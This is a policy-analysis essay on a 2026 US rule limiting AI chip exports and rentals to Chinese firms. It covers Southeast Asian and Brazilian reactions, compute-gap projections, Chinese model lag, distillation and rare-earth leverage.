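The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that he would let Washington require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

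Anwar was talking about factories, although the headline makes his remarks sound like an answer to the November rule. BIS does not require American companies to send their Malaysian output home, and he did not address Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips. His position could still cause trouble because Malaysia has a large chip-packaging industry, and BIS now wants factories to make stricter checks before producing or packaging advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

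Singapore offered to help American officials do more checks on how companies there use their chips, though Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls, Tham reports. The two governments agreed on 17 November to work out arrangements for "trusted access". *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) adds that Singapore is again examining whether Megaspeed broke local law.

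Indonesia also chose dialogue. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a common position across ministries, stricter oversight of data centres, and talks with Washington. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) quotes her urging operators to know their customers and what those customers run. The American exemption for recommender systems is hard to apply without the second piece of information. She also said most AI services that Indonesians use fall outside the rule. An Indonesian company still needs a licence, however, to import a new AI server.

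Thai officials mostly played down the rule. The Board of Investment, which approves incentives for foreign investors, said the rule would not affect Thailand because its main digital investors are American, as the business newspaper bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports. The central bank also expected a limited impact, though its forecast was conditional, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

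The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried about projects worth 750 billion baht (over $20 billion). It sorted them into three risk groups by their dependence on American technology and their closeness to Chinese companies, according to bangkokbiznews. These groups are more useful than a single national forecast because an American cloud company in Bangkok and a local firm with one Chinese tenant face different problems.

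Brazil is an unusual target for the rule, since the best-known diversion cases ran through Southeast Asia. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule doesn't explain the choice and suggests that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in Ceará state. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to the data centre there for ByteDance.

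If that is the reason, the country-wide licence adds little. Sellers already needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's own data centre, and the new rental limit would apply if a Brazilian operator bought the chips and leased them to ByteDance. The licence mainly affects other Brazilian buyers. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, mentions a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that benefit from Redata, an incentive programme.

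By early December, none of the four Southeast Asian governments had responded to the rule by announcing a switch to Chinese chips. This only weakly supports restriction, because less than three weeks had passed and promising to cooperate is easy.

Nvidia has also made it harder to judge how these governments respond to licensing. In late November, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told customers in all four countries that Nvidia had blocked deliveries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Antara News. BIS had required licences but had not stopped sales. The governments are therefore responding to a near-total halt, and it is unclear whether it is temporary.

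The halt also treats Singapore, which admitted inspectors in 2025, no better than its neighbours. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that trusted partners would keep their access to American technology and named Singapore and Indonesia as countries he hoped to work with, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). Cooperation will look more worthwhile to such countries if the servers then arrive.

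President Trump made the reward still less certain in November, when he announced a separate plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. According to Xinhua, the Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that this could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline. The White House may therefore discourage American cloud companies from operating in Malaysia at all, even though BIS favours them there because it trusts them more.

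### Whether countries turn to Chinese chips

Analysts at CSIS and ITIF predicted that middle-tier countries would respond to caps by buying from Chinese suppliers or forming their own bloc. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that if Washington keeps changing the terms, middle powers have reason to spread their purchases and build AI infrastructure that no single country controls.

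The closest thing to confirmation that Chinese technology would replace American chips came in May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took this as proof that the replacement had already begun. The ministry withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

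Even the announced plan was small. If a unit meant one Ascend 910B, which has about a third of the computing power of an H100, the total would be around 1,000 H100e, a fifth of what INF Tech rents in Jakarta. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the 910B, an older chip, to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in quantities in the low thousands, but had not closed a deal.

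The main reason is that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. Tan makes this point, as do Bresnick and two colleagues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026).

These small numbers do not refute the critics' forecast, which was about what countries would do when they could not get American chips. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, so it had little reason to want Ascend chips. The halt in shipments is the first real test of the forecast, but Huawei probably cannot take much advantage of it yet. That could change if the restrictions last until Huawei's output has grown.

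No rival bloc has appeared either. The Gulf states call their projects "sovereign AI" but use Nvidia chips supplied under American conditions. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, and the UAE joined in January 2026. So far, the countries with the most money to build an alternative have preferred to seek better terms from Washington.

China is gaining ground in AI models. Bresnick reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, and many run it on American chips. A government can therefore buy only Nvidia hardware and still have its companies depend on Chinese AI. This weakens the case for open sale, because exporting American chips does not ensure that people use American models on them. Restricting Chinese tenants would not prevent this dependence either, since an American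 provider can run a freely downloadable Chinese model without renting computing power to a Chinese company.

### Judging countries by stated criteria

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, has proposed that the United States judge countries by stated criteria. This would combine some of the predictability of caps with the bargaining power of conditional access. Governments would know what they had to do to get chips, and could expect to get them if they did it.

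Recent experience suggests the criteria might include a record of chip imports, permits for re-export, access for American inspectors and a duty on data centres to identify their end users. Singapore does well on inspections. Malaysia has the permits but not the import records. The UAE has accepted strict conditions for particular data centres, which is a narrower commitment than policing every trader in the country.

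Brazil would gain most from such a list. BIS has told Brazil only that it is one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", so its government cannot know whether to change its customs rules, inspect the site at Pecém or persuade ByteDance to leave. Malaysia would at least learn whether its ban on serving the blacklisted companies counts in its favour.

If Washington states its criteria for access, a government can pass a law to meet them and then not enforce it, as Malaysia's export permit shows, so the criteria would also have to cover inspections and prosecutions. Chatham House adds that rules set by one country leave gaps between jurisdictions, and recommends shared limits on large-scale training and shared checks on cloud customers. Japan and Norway, which both host Chinese tenants, would have to join for these measures to work.

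Published security criteria would also limit what Washington could ask for. It can now approve chips in return for investment in American data centres, or withhold them during a trade dispute. If a country met the criteria, refusing it for some other reason would be harder to defend. Losing this discretion would be good for Malaysia and Brazil, but an administration that has obtained trillions of dollars in Gulf pledges may not want to give it up.

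## How much closing these routes would slow China

Server deliveries to Southeast Asia stopped within days of the November 2026 rule, but any effect on Chinese AI will take much longer to appear. The evidence so far is projections of how much computing power China would lose and measurements of how good its models became while it could still rent it abroad.

### Two scenarios for 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published estimates of the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States relative to all the compute available to Chinese firms. The estimates cover two policies.

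Under a transactional policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese firms rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

Under strict enforcement, Washington would close off remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. This would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap would reach 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fall to 5 times if it grows quickly.

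The 2030 figures are easier to compare as the compute Chinese firms would have for every 100 units in the United States:

| | Slow growth in Chinese chip production | Fast growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional policy | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |

Strict enforcement leaves China 13 or 14 units worse off, and fast growth in chip production leaves it better off by about the same amount. Chinese production therefore seems to be independent of American policy in the projection. If restriction caused much of the growth, as in the self-reliance argument, the gain from fast growth should be larger in the second row.

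If the self-reliance argument is right, strict enforcement would come with fast growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. China would have 20 units by 2030 either way, so strict enforcement would gain Washington only a wider gap in the years before then. But under the transactional policy, many of the 20 units would be chips that an American company could switch off, whereas under strict enforcement most would be China's own.

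### How much of the effect comes from remote access

Rhodium Group's headline figures for strict enforcement combine remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. ChinaTalk's count of the compute available to Chinese companies allows a rough split between the first two. Removing every chip these companies rent in third countries would raise the gap from 6 to about 8.7, and removing the smuggled chips as well would raise it to about 11.3. On these figures, remote access accounts for roughly half of the combined effect.

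The true share could be higher at first, because enforcement cannot remove the smuggled chips already in China. Few of the H200s licensed for export to China have entered the mainland, but the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to China's compute if Beijing let them in.

The November rule is also weaker than the strict scenario because it lets Chinese firms rent computing power inside the United States, exempts recommender systems, and allows BIS to approve leases case by case. A gap of 12 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the rule's effect than to a forecast of it.

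AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's December analysis, gives an early sign of the effect's size. It reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the $3 per chip-hour in the Datasection contracts, a three-year lease costs about $79,000 per chip, so that sum would rent about 160,000 Blackwell chips (some 370,000 H100e) for three years, or about two fifths of what Chinese companies appear to rent in third countries. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the business may involve other customers or capacity that nobody has built yet, and a delayed deal can still get a licence.

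Nanos and colleagues add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If American companies buy them, they will gain computing power that Chinese companies lose, which will widen the gap between the two countries.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find the American model that a Chinese one matches and count the time between the two releases.

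Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and US models with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A later Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

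Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. In an April 2026 test, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, UK AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months.

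The lag also depends on the task. In the British tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model 4.3 months older on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). On a simulated network where it had to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as an American model nearly seven months older. Long tasks are closer to the work that would make a model valuable or dangerous, so the longer lag is probably more informative.

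Sources disagreed most sharply about China's lag over Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings from the evaluator Arena, where K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly worse than the newest American models on cyber tasks. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, estimated the overall lag at four months or more, and most likely six.

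Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It reached the level of one proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a separate index it scored 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

Most of the 2026 results therefore fall between four and eight months. The lag in months is shorter than in 2025, but Epoch AI's scores suggest that the gap in capability has hardly changed. In late 2025 the best American model scored 154 on Epoch's index and the best Chinese ones about 145, a gap of about 9 points. In 2026 the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points. The same gap now takes fewer months to cover because the frontier is moving faster, a point thezvi also makes.

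### Why chip controls do not explain the gap

Developers trained all of these models before the November rule took effect, so we can't use them to judge what it will do. We also can't conclude from them that the earlier controls failed, because Chinese models might have caught up completely without those controls.

The effect of export controls is hard to isolate, partly because money also limits how much compute Chinese labs can get. Liang Wenfeng blamed the chip embargo for DeepSeek's shortage of compute, but Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

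Two estimates from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* roughly separate the two causes: controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together these give a gap of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, close to the sixfold gap in the strict scenario. If the controls disappeared and spending stayed the same, the gap would still be fourfold. But spending would probably rise, because Chinese companies could then buy chips that nobody is now allowed to sell them.

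Distillation is harder to account for. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

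Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to China's progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, and none has published a measurement.

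The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one reason Kimi K3 is weak at writing attacks on software. This is plausible because a developer can copy only the skills that appear in the outputs it collects, and American companies block many requests for attacks. But a developer that concentrated on coding benchmarks might get similarly uneven results without distillation.

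Better methods also weaken the connection between chips and results. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 145. xAI's Grok 3, released nine months earlier, took about 80 times as many and scored 139. Some of Moonshot's advantage may come from distillation and some from published research, but very little of it can come from having more chips.

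### What the rental limit would stop

Kimi K2 Thinking is small enough that Moonshot could have trained it on rented chips without reaching the November limit of 12 million TPP. About 333 B200s fit under that limit. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and finish the training in just over five months.

Newer models are larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total would be

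6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The same 333 chips would need about two years for this, which is too slow for a company that wants to stay near the frontier. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would need about three and a half months. The limit would have done little to stop the best Chinese models of 2025, but it matters for models as large as the newest one.

These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute to run experiments that fail, generate training data and serve customers. A lab that loses its rented chips may still be able to train its next model, but with fewer attempts to get it right.

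### Turning compute into lead time

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, explains why the American lead does not grow by a fixed number of months with each doubling of the compute gap. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments at once, but many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of the compute ratio.

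At that rate, the Chinese lab would make about 6.3 months' worth of American progress in a year, so the American lead should grow by nearly six months each year. The measured lead has not grown. Either the estimate of 1.9 is too high or Chinese labs regain about six months each year by other means, such as distillation, published research and theft.

Suppose strict enforcement doubles the American lab's computing advantage from 3.5 to 7 times. Under the same square-root rule, American research would be about 2.7 times as fast as Chinese research, so the Chinese lab would make as much progress in a year as the American lab makes in 4.4 months. The American lead would grow by about two months more each year than it would with the 3.5-times advantage. Ending the catching-up altogether would add about six months a year to the lead.

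This is only an illustration, but if the lead is six months now and Chinese labs keep copying as successfully as before, strict enforcement would take about three years to extend it to 12 months. Anthropic asks for action against distillation as well as tighter controls, and on these numbers it would need both to reach its target of 12 to 24 months.

The US lead also depends on how each country divides its chips among its labs. AI Futures Project gives this as a reason why five times the compute might produce a lead of only three to six months. China could respond by pooling its chips. If one Chinese lab had all of China's compute while five American labs split America's equally, each American lab would have only 1.2 times the Chinese lab's compute with a US total 6 times China's, but 2.4 times with a US total 12 times China's. Strict enforcement could therefore determine whether pooling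 is enough for China to catch up.

Pooling on this scale is still a long way off. In a CSIS paper, Barath Harithas describes a national network, launched in 2022, that Beijing wanted to link over 300 exaFLOPS of computing power by 2025. At the speed per chip he uses, that equals about 75,000 H100s. He also warns that China could disguise large clusters as aluminium smelters or other heavy industry, and that Washington might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late.

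Parrack expects extra compute to speed up research more as AI systems do more of the work, because the added chips can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. If he is right, the same restriction would add more lead time in 2028 than in 2026. The argument for acting early depends heavily on this prediction, because the record so far gives that argument little support.

Compute has a more direct effect on how much AI a country can use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. With half the chips, a country can run roughly half as many copies of the same model. Restriction could therefore limit Chinese use of AI in business and the armed forces even if the best Chinese model stayed six months behind, an effect that measuring the gap in months would not capture.

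### Can Chinese chips fill the hole?

Chinese factories cannot yet replace the computing power the rule could take away. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith put Huawei's output for the year at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's range equals about 140,000 to 370,000 H100e, so at that rate it would need two and a half to six years to replace the roughly 890,000 H100e that Chinese companies appear to rent in third countries.

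Individual Chinese chips are also further behind than the forecasts ITIF reported in 2025 had predicted. Feith testified a year later that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still fell short of Nvidia's H100. He estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) likewise says the American hardware advantage is growing rapidly.

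Chinese companies, however, held 41 percent of China's market for AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022, according to Mills (2026) in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions may help these companies in a way that subsidies never could.

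Guaranteed customers help a chipmaker invest and improve its software. But when chips are scarce, a chipmaker can gain market share without producing many, and Beijing itself created part of the demand for Chinese chips by restricting imports of the H200 and pressing technology companies to buy domestic ones. Renting abroad let those companies keep using Nvidia hardware without importing it. The November rule therefore adds customers for Huawei when it cannot supply the ones it already has. The rule could matter more by 2030 if production is no longer the bottleneck.

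In the meantime, Chinese developers may train models in China and run them overseas, according to SemiAnalysis's view as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. They could do this with leases below the limit, and each chip they rented abroad to run models would free one at home for training. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad would make it harder to serve domestic customers this way than foreign ones.

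American Action Forum warns that controls raise American companies' compliance costs and may reduce their market share abroad. While chips are scarce, the companies can probably sell most of the affected hardware to other buyers, but this would be much harder if demand slumped.

### Rare earths

China's best means of retaliation lie outside computing. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 and its partners across the AI supply chain. They rate the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China dominant in critical raw materials. These include rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons, hard drives and the machines that make chips.

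In April 2025, after large American tariff increases, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers soon ran short of parts. In late September, BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign-made chips.

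Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce that suspended Beijing's October controls and Washington's ownership rule for a year. Beijing had obtained the suspension of a major American export control within about six weeks of its introduction, and it kept part of its own leverage because its April licensing system remained in place.

The episode is better evidence of whether strict enforcement would last than of how it would affect AI. The strict scenario requires Washington to keep its controls for years. Rhodium Group itself considers a muddled middle course most likely, partly because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation to stop the United States from committing fully. But that fear did not stop the Trump administration from issuing the November rule days before the president left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

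### Where projections and observations agree and clash

Other estimates broadly support the scenarios' starting point. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute capacity, and Parrack estimates nine times. These estimates may count rented and smuggled chips differently, but they all put the United States well ahead. The evidence on Huawei also fits the projection that strict enforcement would widen the gap in 2027, before new Chinese production could make much difference.

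The disagreement is over how much an advantage in chips improves a country's AI. Wang puts the American lead at only six to nine months despite the sevenfold advantage in compute, and Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides equal in AI models. Someone who knew only the compute figures would have expected a much longer lead. A projected gap of 12 or 17 times is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies would have fewer chips for experiments and customers, but rather poor evidence that their best models would fall years behind.

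Delayed releases may provide the first test of the rule's effect. On 28 November, EconoTimes reported that US limits could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. A missed November launch would be weak evidence, because the rule was then nine days old, existing leases had until February to get a licence, and developers miss launch dates for many reasons. Long delays at several Chinese labs through 2027, while American labs kept to their usual pace, would be much stronger evidence.
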